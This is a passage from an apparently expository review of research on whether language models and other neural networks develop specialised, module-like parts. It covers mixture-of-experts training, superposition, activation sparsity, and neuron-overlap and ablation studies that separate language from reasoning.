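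None of these four benchmarks focuses on social reasoning, so the evidence that social tasks *need* the social expert is weaker. It comes largely from steering tests, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues left only the language expert and one other switched on and compared the model's replies. With the social expert off, the replies were more analytical in tone and less empathetic. These replies are unscored examples, and a change of tone is much weaker evidence than a measured loss of ability.

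They also used the contrasts that neuroscientists use to find brain networks, looking for the units in the model that responded most selectively. The contrast for effortful thinking mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language contrast picked out units in the language expert in early layers but in the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind contrast, which had only ten pairs of items, worked poorly.

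The same recipe did not always work in a more conventional design, where the experts shared one attention mechanism and had only separate feedforward networks. The experts in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model specialised as intended, but those in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family did not, even with the same four experts, labels and training stages.

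### Separate parts without separate jobs

That failure illustrates the main objection to building modules in, which is that after training, several parts may still do the same job or some may do nothing. How often this happens in language models is hard to judge, because nobody knows the correct way to divide the work of processing ordinary text. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) therefore invented tasks with a known correct division for their paper *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*

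In the simplest version, the network receives two random inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a label *c* that identifies which rule applies. The answer is *y* = α_c *x*₁ + β_c *x*₂, with a separate pair of coefficients for each rule. With four rules and four modules, the obvious solution is one module per rule. Harder versions, designed for attention and recurrent networks, use rules for looking up items in a sequence or updating a running state.

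Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of model. The first was a monolithic network, with no modules. The second had one module per rule, and each module produced an answer and a confidence score that determined the answer's weight in the combined output. The third was also modular but chose its modules based on the rule label alone, so the input numbers couldn't affect the choice. The fourth used the correct module for each rule, assigned in advance. The researchers trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules.

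They measured two ways of going wrong. Collapse means that some modules go unused. For *R* equally common rules and *R* modules, one measure of it is

collapse = 1 − *R* × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

With four modules that each do a quarter of the work, this is 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. If one of them does nothing, it is 1. The other failure is poor specialisation, which they measured partly by how far the pattern of use was from a one-to-one match between rules and modules. A network that picks modules at random avoids collapse because it uses them all equally, but none of them specialises. Load balancing of the kind used in Branch-Train-MiX guards against collapse but not poor specialisation. In Branch-Train-MiX, it brought the code expert back into use, but that expert then became dominant on maths as well as code.

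The models with correct assignments performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks beat monolithic ones only by a small margin. Some of their modules were underused, and the modules specialised poorly. Both problems grew with the number of rules. Choosing modules from the rule label alone helped a little, but these networks fell well short of a clean division of rules among modules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did as well or better.

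This is strong evidence that the problem is in training. The modular networks could represent the perfect solution, which would have given them lower error, but gradient descent didn't find it. A module that is slightly better early on gets used more and so learns more. In a design that runs only the top-scoring experts, an expert that is never chosen gets no training signal. However, Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model. They also gave every network unlimited fresh data, so the results provide little evidence about whether modules help when examples are scarce.

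### What made parts specialise

Béna and Goodman found that sparse wiring alone rarely produces specialisation in two-part networks. In their 2025 paper, they also varied the size of the two halves, the number of connections between them, the correlation between the two digits, and whether each half received one digit or both.

When each half received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of cross-connections, because information about the other digit could only get in through them. When both halves received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on size, appearing when a half was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation also increased when the two inputs came from different datasets, and when the halves had to pass their results through a bottleneck of five neurons before the output. It changed over time as information passed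 between the halves, so a half could be specialised at one moment and less so a few steps later.

A task that divides into separate parts is not enough by itself to produce modules. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to hold two independent items in memory. Without a penalty on the information shared between two groups of units, the units responded to a mixture of both items.

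In a standard mixture of experts, all the experts in a layer read from the same residual stream, and each may be large enough to learn many jobs. If Béna and Goodman's results from tiny networks carry over, these are poor conditions for specialisation. Branch-Train-MiX, FlexOlmo and MiCRo compensated by controlling what each expert initially learned from. MiCRo's more reliable version also gave each expert its own attention, which is closer to having a separate input. That might explain why it specialised where the version with shared attention failed, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test this.

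## Why transformers may become modular without being designed to

FlexOlmo and MiCRo both relied on sorted training data to give each part of the model its own job, and MiCRo's recipe still failed in some versions. Nobody sorts data this way for an ordinary dense transformer. Hanna and colleagues note that current language models have no explicit division between formal and functional competence, and they leave open whether one has formed anyway. Both how transformers process text and how they learn give reasons to expect some division of labour, but there is also a strong reason to expect individual neurons to do several jobs.

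### Attention heads with recognisable jobs

Mahowald and colleagues argue that transformers encourage specialised parts "to some extent", because different attention heads can attend to different features of the input. Each head's own weights determine which earlier tokens it reads and what it copies from them. One head can link a verb to its subject while another in the same layer links a pronoun to a name.

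A well-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Harriet Okafor" and later "Harriet" again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it, so the position of "Okafor" is marked with "Harriet". At the second "Harriet", the induction head finds that position and raises the probability of "Okafor". It can do the same for a variable name in a program or a newly invented word.

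An induction head does a specialised job, but that job doesn't match a domain such as grammar or arithmetic. The head might count as part of a module for copying, but many other abilities probably depend on copying too. It could also do something unrelated on other text, since training only rewards better predictions. Rushing and Nanda found that other components compensated when they removed single heads, which suggests that components' jobs overlap.

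### Few neurons active at a time

A second reason to expect specialisation is that training can leave few feedforward neurons active on any given token. Many older transformers use the nonlinear function ReLU in each of these neurons. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a neuron at zero adds nothing to the output. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the active neurons in T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each feedforward network. Before training, about half were active on a given token, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons. Which neurons were active varied between tokens. In the first layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than a tenth of the time, but every neuron was active at least occasionally.

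*BitSparse* (2026) reports a similar figure for a newer model with 8 billion parameters, in which about 93% of feedforward activations are zero. That model uses a squared version of ReLU, but most current language models use smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest activations to zero and measured what share a model could lose while keeping 99% of its accuracy. Across 13 pretrained models, this share ranged from 44% to 74% and tended to rise with model size. By this measure, these models still need between a quarter and just over half of their neurons on a given token.

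Sparse activity makes it easier for neurons to specialise, but it isn't evidence of modules. A model could use one set of 83 neurons for one test of grammar and a completely different set for the next, with no group of neurons devoted to grammar. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on pictures with random labels, which gave it nothing meaningful to divide up, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. They suspect that the training process causes the sparsity, because they showed that the first updates push activations down in a simplified network.

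### The interference argument

Han and colleagues found that tasks from the same cognitive domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. They propose that training would separate skills because information for different skills could collide and become hard to read if the same neurons carried it all in a mixed code. In their example, a model predicting the next word at the end of a detective novel might have to rule out suspects by deduction, work out people's motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through a certain window, all while parsing the sentences.

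Mixed neurons could also cause learning on one task to interfere with another. Suppose a model computes an answer as a weighted sum of neuron activations, *w*·*a* on an arithmetic problem and *w*·*b* on a grammar problem. After an error in arithmetic, gradient descent changes *w* by η*a*, where η is a small number. This changes the output on the grammar problem by η(*a*·*b*). If the two problems activate different neurons, *a*·*b* is zero and the grammar output stays the same. But if *a* = (1, 1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1, 1), they share the middle neuron, so *a*·*b* is 1 and each correction to arithmetic also shifts the grammar output by η.

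The argument has a gap, because two patterns of activity can share neurons without interfering if their directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example of two mixed neurons, *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (1, −1), so *a*·*b* is still zero. In a ReLU network, avoiding interference does require separate neurons, because activations are never negative and the products can't cancel. Most current models use gated neurons whose activations can have either sign, so the argument gives less reason to expect separate neurons in them. Pretraining also mixes many kinds of text in every batch, so later updates can quickly repair any damage to grammar. Interference would then slow learning more than it would erase skills.

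Han and colleagues contrast this explanation with one based on energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and active neurons use a lot of it. A brain with a separate set of neurons for each kind of task can leave most of them quiet at any moment, so specialisation may have evolved because it saves energy, whether or not it helps with thinking. Neuroscientists can't easily separate the two explanations by studying brains alone. Language models don't face the same pressure to save energy, because their training objective doesn't penalise active neurons and a standard transformer does the same multiplications whether an activation is zero or not. If modules still form in language models, that pressure can't be necessary for modularity.

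That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that interference causes modularity. Han and colleagues studied trained models and did not test whether modularity changed with the amount of interference. The sparsity results also suggest another possible cause. If training lowers activations even when the labels are random, then language models do face a pressure to keep neurons inactive, though it is unrelated to energy.

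### Many features in shared neurons

The main reason to doubt that training separates skills is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in two dimensions like the corners of a pentagon.

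Recovering a feature means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the dot products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest.

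This fails when two features occur together. Suppose the first and third are both present. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which falls to zero after the subtraction, while the absent second feature, between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which falls to 0.31. The network would miss both real features and detect one that isn't there. Han and colleagues describe this collision, but it matters less if such pairs are rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to *p*, the probability that it is present, while the chance that two independent features are both present is *p*². If *p* is one in a thousand, they occur together once in a million inputs.

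Toy networks therefore tend to keep features apart if they often occur together and let them share dimensions if they rarely do. In a language model, the same tendency could produce a neuron that responds to both Dutch recipes and Python error messages. It would also separate different aspects of grammar, since sentences use many of them at once. Neither outcome looks like a set of modules with one domain each. The detective novel example gives a good reason to separate skills that a model needs at the same moment, but interference during learning is the only reason to separate skills that it needs at different times.

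Correlations between real features complicate this picture. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between related words could make the networks more accurate. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, for example, so some signal from one helps predict the other. Related words then formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as it commonly does for language models. Superposition can therefore group features by topic. However, these networks only store and retrieve words, and a cluster of related words isn't a part of the network that does a particular job.

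Computing with packed features is also harder than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof that, for a broad class of tasks, computing *m* outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. This is many more than storage requires, but the bound still allows a network with far fewer neurons than outputs.

It is difficult to tell from a language model's neurons how much superposition the model has. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they can also appear in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Modules could survive some superposition, as long as the features that share neurons belong to the same job. Only measurements on trained models can show whether features share neurons mostly within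 domains or across them.

### Early evidence from T5

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out whether transformers become modular without being designed to, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. They studied T5, a dense model, and Switch Transformer, a similar model in which every other layer is a mixture of experts.

They first labelled what each neuron was good at, using 576 small yes-or-no problems: 529 about the meaning of an ambiguous word, 39 about whether a stated fact was true, and eight from standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each neuron and problem, they ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each and checked how consistently the "yes" texts came first. A neuron that responds strongly to "bank" near rivers and weakly to "bank" near money would score well on that word.

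They then compared the top 1% of neurons for each problem. Problems of the same kind shared many more neurons than problems of different kinds. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1% everywhere, as expected by chance. Specialisation was far from complete, since neurons good at recognising facts were also good at the language tasks more often than they would be by chance.

To look for larger parts, Zhang and colleagues divided each of T5's feedforward networks into 16 groups of neurons, based on correlations between the neurons, without changing the model. They called a group "functional" if it contained far more of the top neurons for one kind of problem than expected by chance. In T5, 34% of groups were functional for word meanings, 21% for facts and 12% for language tasks. When neurons were grouped at random, the figures were 25%, 6% and 0.7%. The 25% shows that the statistical test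 was too lenient for word meanings, because it assumed that the problems were independent and they weren't. The differences for facts and language tasks are more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues then added noise to the groups that seemed most important for the language tasks. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered T5's average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing. When the share of disturbed groups was above 6%, this did more damage than adding noise to the same number of top neurons chosen individually, which suggests that neurons in a group work together. But they measured the damage only on language tasks, not on word senses or facts, so the experiment did not test whether the damage was selective.

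The results for Switch Transformer were weaker. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 74.5 on seven tasks when it could use only the functional experts in its last layers, 72.8 when it could use only other experts, and 73.2 without restrictions. The other experts could evidently handle the tasks almost as well, at least after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch to see when the groups formed. They ranked the groups by how good they were at each problem and compared the rankings at successive points in training. The rankings of groups became stable after about 15% of pretraining, while the rankings of individual neurons took about 75%. They concluded that training first sets up a coarse modular structure and then settles what each neuron does. The difference can't be due only to averages over many neurons being steadier than single neurons, because random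 groups took longer to stabilise than the groups they had identified. For T5, however, they defined the groups using the finished model, so the result doesn't show whether the model had other groupings earlier.

### Fine-tuning a dense model as a mixture of experts

If a dense model contains useful groups of neurons, it might learn better when training takes them into account. Qiu and colleagues tested this by turning one or two feedforward networks of a pretrained model into mixtures of experts, usually with 64 experts each. They grouped neurons with similar stored input vectors, *kᵢ*, since such neurons tend to be active together. The router needs no training. It scores each expert by the dot product of the incoming vector *x* with the average *kᵢ* of the expert's neurons, which equals the average input those neurons would receive. The model typically runs a quarter or half of the experts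 on each token. The conversion adds no parameters, because the experts are made of neurons the model already had.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the converted models and ordinary versions in the same way. In most experiments they used LoRA, a cheap method that trains small additional matrices in the attention layers and leaves the feedforward networks frozen. The converted models did slightly better:

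| Model | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | As a mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Eight language tasks | 84.35 | 85.09 |
| GPT2-XL | Eight language tasks | 84.61 | 85.45 |
| Llama2-7B | MMLU exam questions | 46.96 | 47.58 |
| Llama-30B | MMLU exam questions | 56.18 | 57.11 |

The BERT and GPT-2 scores are averages of three runs, but the scores for the two Llama models come from single runs, so a Llama improvement of less than one point could be due to chance. The largest gain was for T5-Base trained on six small tasks together, where the average score rose from 65.7 to 73.3.

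In follow-up experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that a model whose neurons were assigned to experts at random did slightly worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning, so the grouping matters. Splitting a model into experts only after fine-tuning gave no gain on average. But when they fine-tuned the model as a mixture of experts and then merged the experts back into a dense network, it kept nearly all of the improvement. The benefit therefore arises during fine-tuning, and users can run the finished model in its original dense form.

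Qiu and colleagues think that skipping experts prevents negative transfer by blocking neurons that would otherwise push the updates in an unhelpful direction. Training with only the experts that the router would normally skip gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, even though more neurons were active than in the successful version. The large gain from learning six tasks together also fits this explanation, because tasks then have more opportunity to interfere with each other. These results are probably the best support here for the learning half of Han and colleagues' argument, but they concern fine-tuning. They show that existing groups can reduce interference, not that interference created the groups.

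The groups were not cleanly divided by task either. Some experts were active mainly on certain tasks, but others were used heavily on all eight. Converting too many layers also removed the benefit. In GPT2-XL, the average score over five tasks rose from 78.9 to 79.4 when every second layer in the later half of the model was converted to a mixture of experts, but fell to 78.2 when every second layer in the whole model was converted. The study did not include harder tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

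### The first steps of training

The interference argument concerns training, so it is best tested on a model that is still learning. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch and ran attribution patching after every step on 14 tasks in grammar, physical reasoning and reasoning about other minds. For each task, they kept the top 1% of feedforward neurons (983 neurons), then measured the fraction of these neurons shared between pairs of tasks.

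Li and Li's main finding concerns two nearly identical tasks in which the model has to choose the noun form that fits the word before it. One uses regular nouns, such as "boy" after "that" and "boys" after "those", and the other uses irregular nouns, such as "axis" and "axes". Before the first update, when the weights were still random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline of 4.2%. The baseline is the average overlap, one step into training, between each of these tasks and a third version with an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish".

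A random network can't choose the right noun, so this overlap must come from the inputs and the architecture. Part of the explanation may be that the last token before the answer changes in the same way in both tasks, from a word like "that" to one like "those". About 40% of the top neurons are in the first layer, and in Pythia models the first feedforward network receives only the current token, so the same neurons are likely to rank highly in both tasks. In the third version, the current token is an adjective that doesn't change, so no first-layer neuron should respond differently, and Li and Li did find scores of exactly zero there. However, they don't settle on a cause, and one of their experiments seems to conflict with this explanation, since inserting a random word before the noun did not remove the first-layer neurons.

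The overlap stayed about the same for 17 steps. It rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19, fluctuated for a while, and rose by another 15.4 points at step 80, which took it above 50%. A second training run had a similar pattern, with jumps around steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. But the neurons in the shared group kept changing. In the first run, only 165 neurons were in the group at both step 24 and step 80, and more than 1,100 entered and left at least three times.

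Li and Li conclude that avoiding interference can't be the origin of the division, because the overlap existed before the model had learned anything. They are right about the initial overlap, and their point matters to anyone who measures overlap in a finished model, since some of it may come from similar inputs. An untrained copy of the same model would show how much. But most of the overlap appeared during learning, and only in grammar. Physical reasoning and reasoning about other minds barely improved in these runs, and those tasks showed no lasting increase in overlap. Interference could still have influenced what happened after step 0.

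The two noun tasks are also a poor test of the argument. They need almost the same skill, so sharing neurons should help with both, and interference should not lead training to separate them. Li and Li looked for direct signs of conflict by checking whether different tasks pushed the shared neurons in different directions. They found a clear cycle of conflict and recovery in one run but only a faint one in the other.

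The measurements stop at about step 165, roughly the first 0.1% of a standard 143,000-step Pythia run. Zhang and colleagues' groups became stable after about 15% of pretraining, a stage that Li and Li did not reach. The second jump may be less special than it looks, because the overlap later fell by 15.1 points and recovered by 14.9 within two steps, and Li and Li could not explain why. The two runs used different numerical precision and may have differed in other ways. All the detailed results come from one small model and one grammatical construction. Since the model never learned physical reasoning, Li and Li could not test whether its neurons for grammar and for physics would have become more separate.

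## Whether language and reasoning use separate parts of dense models

Dense models larger than Pythia-410M can handle both grammar and reasoning, and researchers have used several methods to look for separate parts for each. Their conclusions range from no single language region to a set of modules much like the brain's. The evidence favours partial separation in large models, where the neurons that matter most for grammar are mostly different from those that matter most for reasoning, but the separation fades once less important neurons are included.

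### Borrowing a method from brain scanning

Before MiCRo, four of its researchers looked for a language network in ordinary models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, much as neuroscientists do with people. They recorded the residual stream after each layer and counted each entry of that vector as a unit, so a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated a *t*-value by dividing the difference between its average responses to sentences and to non-words by the standard error of that difference. They called the 1% of units with the highest *t*-values the model's "language network".

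Setting these language units to zero severely impaired the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model mostly repeated the word "fool". With a random 1% of units set to zero instead, it continued "jumps over the lazy dog". Setting even the top 0.125% to zero clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while doing the same to random units had little effect. The language units also responded more strongly to sentences than to equations or code.

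Large activations alone would not put a unit in the top 1%, which weakens Hanna and colleagues' suggestion that these units are outliers with unusually large activations. A *t*-value doesn't depend on scale. If all of a unit's activations became 20 times larger, the difference in means and its standard error would both grow 20-fold, and *t* would stay the same. But an outlier could still respond slightly and very consistently more to sentences, so random units with similar typical activation would have been a better control.

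A bigger problem is that removing a model's language units doesn't affect only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues grant that a model without these units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. They contrast this with the brain, where reasoning can survive the loss of language. Units that every task needs aren't a module, even if they respond more strongly to sentences than to other input, and the same is true of MiCRo's language expert.

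The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for effortful thinking by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units for social reasoning by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, maps or signs. Ablation produced the expected pattern in only three of ten models for maths and four of ten for social reasoning.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the top 1% of units for maths or social reasoning did not harm performance significantly more than zeroing random units or the least responsive ones. On one maths test, zeroing the least responsive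 units did the most harm. Zeroing the maths units also harmed performance on social tasks more than zeroing the social units did. The small set of stories may partly explain these results, and Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units. Still, how strongly units respond to a kind of problem seems to be a poor guide to whether a model needs them to solve it.

### Ten tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters

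Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits by scoring parts of each model by their effect on the answer. The five models came from different families and had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", using "ever" only where it is allowed, naming a category (roses are flowers) and forming the plural of an invented noun (one "trult", two "trults"). The five functional tasks were identifying who received an object, tracking which box holds what, stating an object's colour, choosing an end year later than the start year, and naming a country's capital. The researchers left out social reasoning because models of this size are generally poor at it.

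The median overlap (IoU) was 0.15 between circuits for two formal tasks, 0.11 between circuits for a formal and a functional task, and 0.11 between circuits for two functional tasks. If these models had a language region like the brain's, circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

The larger overlaps were within narrower groups. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and the three tasks that involve tracking people or objects overlapped by 0.27 on average. The category task grouped with those three and not with grammar. Knowing that a rose is a flower could count as general knowledge instead of word meaning, so this task may not be purely formal.

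The circuits for formal and functional tasks might overlap partly because both kinds of task are presented in words. Hanna and colleagues checked this with two tasks that involve almost no language, solving sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for formal tasks, so shared language processing doesn't seem to be the main cause.

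Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every feedforward network (MLP) in the model, and that most of the edges common to all circuits connected one MLP to another. They call this shared structure an "MLP backbone". It extends through all the layers, so it isn't just an early stage that processes the words before more specialised parts. They suggest that it accounts for most of the overlap between circuits. This seems inconsistent with their own check, in which leaving out the backbone shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

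The backbone is also weak evidence against modules because each MLP is a single node in this graph, although it contains thousands of neurons. Grammar and arithmetic could use completely different neurons in the same MLP, and their circuits would still share the node.

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median was 0.11 for formal-task circuits tested on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional-task circuits tested on other functional tasks. Between the groups it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The division was sharper when they built circuits from whole components or from units smaller than edges.

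These values are low, though. A circuit had to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task but typically reached only about 0.1 on another task of the same kind. Grammar circuits evidently have something in common, but none is close to being a general grammar module. The comparisons also don't include removing one task's circuit and testing the model on the other tasks, so they don't show whether the model needs that circuit for them.

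### 46 tasks in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters

Han and colleagues ran that kind of removal test on six larger models. They used eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social ones. A physical task might ask whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a social one how Wei feels after Ali praises or shames Wei in front of the class. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of feedforward neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then compared these sets and patched each task's neurons while the model did every other task:

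| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
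| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

In the language row, which matters most here, patching the neurons for one language task substantially damaged other language tasks but barely affected reasoning. Outliers are unlikely to explain this, since removing them should harm all tasks. Testing across domains is also a better control than patching random neurons, because each set of neurons is known to matter for some task.

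An example of free writing fits this pattern. Han and colleagues asked a model with 32 billion parameters how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model still explained correctly that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but it made grammatical mistakes. When they instead set the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong. This is only one example, but the result is very different from the gibberish that AlKhamissi and colleagues got when they removed language units.

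The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If the four domains had equal weight, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. Social reasoning had the weakest result, and its ablation effects were not statistically significant.

Even within a domain, tasks share only a minority of their top neurons, so they don't all use one fixed group. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with an overlap of 12.9% have about 229 in common. With an overlap of 3.0%, they have about 58, whereas random sets would share about one, so tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than chance would produce.

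Han and colleagues also checked whether the overlaps alone would reveal the four domains. They used a clustering procedure to sort the tasks, giving it the number of groups but not the domain labels. The resulting groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so their neurons could overlap even if the tasks need different reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity, the best of which reached an index of only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after a statistical adjustment for similarity. However, the remaining effect was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which capture the meaning of whole sentences, and 0.38 to 0.47 with the three simpler measures. Similar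 content may therefore explain part of the pattern.

Similar answers could also explain some of the overlap. The scores come from the last token before the answer, and the arithmetic tasks all end in a number, so some of their shared neurons may help produce numbers without doing any calculation.

Another check used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, versus 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. The test materials alone evidently don't produce the whole pattern. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size as well as ability, and attribution scores reveal little about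 a skill that a model lacks. An untrained copy of one of the larger models would be another useful control.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models mirror the human brain and that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. The first claim depends on how well their four domains match brain networks, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They also group syllogisms with arithmetic, which doesn't fit Kean and colleagues' results. The second claim relies on brains and language models being independent cases, but they aren't fully independent because the models learned from text that people wrote, which reflects how people divide up subjects.

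### Grouping parts without labelled tasks

All of these studies started with human categories, so they could have missed divisions that nobody thought to look for. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sorted neurons by how active each one was on a varied collection of texts, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

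Their method sorts the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts. It looks for the arrangement with the highest value of

average activation within the pairs × balance of their sizes

The first factor is higher when neurons are grouped with the texts that activate them most. The second factor, which keeps one group from taking in nearly everything, is the harmonic mean of the pairs' sizes, where a pair's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. For two pairs of size 100, this mean is 100, but for pairs of size 190 and 10, it is 19. The algorithm moves each neuron to whichever group gives the best result, does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text changes group.

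The resulting groups had recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues used 20 groups instead of ten, programming split into narrower subjects such as debugging and software systems. Using the average activity of 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier identified a text's category 82% of the time. With groups from *k*-means, a standard clustering method, accuracy was 79%.

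These results show that different subjects activate different neurons, but they can't show that the groups are separate modules. The method puts every neuron in exactly one group, so it would divide any network, modular or not. Yu and colleagues also did not test the groups by ablation. A method that sorts texts by subject is unlikely to find a grammar module, because nearly every text uses grammar.

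Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found less modularity with a coarser method. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as one of those in a layer's feedforward network. They pruned three models from the Llama family separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, to see which matrices kept the most weights. ChatGPT 3.5 tagged the questions with skills from a list based on cognitive science. They combined the pruning results with these tags to score each pairing of skill and matrix, then used an algorithm to look for communities of closely linked skills and of closely linked matrices.

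The communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills did not match broad cognitive functions such as memory, language or social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then tried fine-tuning only the matrices linked to the skills in a set of questions. This was not clearly more accurate than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size, and fine-tuning everything worked best. They compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, whose specialised regions they describe as depending heavily on each other.

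This is reasonable evidence that whole matrices don't specialise by cognitive function, but it doesn't conflict with what Han and colleagues found. One feedforward matrix holds weights for thousands of neurons, so it could include some neurons for grammar and others for physics. The scores may also hide real differences between skills, because they are calculated from the question sets. Two skills that usually appear in the same sets get similar scores even if the model handles them separately. The algorithm formed the communities without labels, but the skills came from a list made by people.

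### Why the two main studies differ

Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues made different choices at almost every step:

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Edges between components | Hidden feedforward neurons |
| Share kept | About 0.7% to 3% on average, depending on the task | 0.1% |
| Models | Five base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six instruction-tuned models, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
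| Tasks | Five formal, five functional | Eight language, 38 reasoning |
| Functional test | Run one task's circuit on another task | Patch one task's neurons during another task |

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Overlap between language tasks was low in both, at 0.15 in the smaller models and 0.10 in the larger ones. The big difference is in how much language tasks overlapped with other tasks, which was 0.11 in the smaller models but only 0.01 in the larger ones. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but it suggests that the main thing to explain is why unrelated tasks overlapped so much more in the smaller models.

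**Share of units kept.** This is the best-tested explanation. Han and colleagues repeated their overlap analysis on all six models, and their ablations on one, with different cut-offs:

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
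| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
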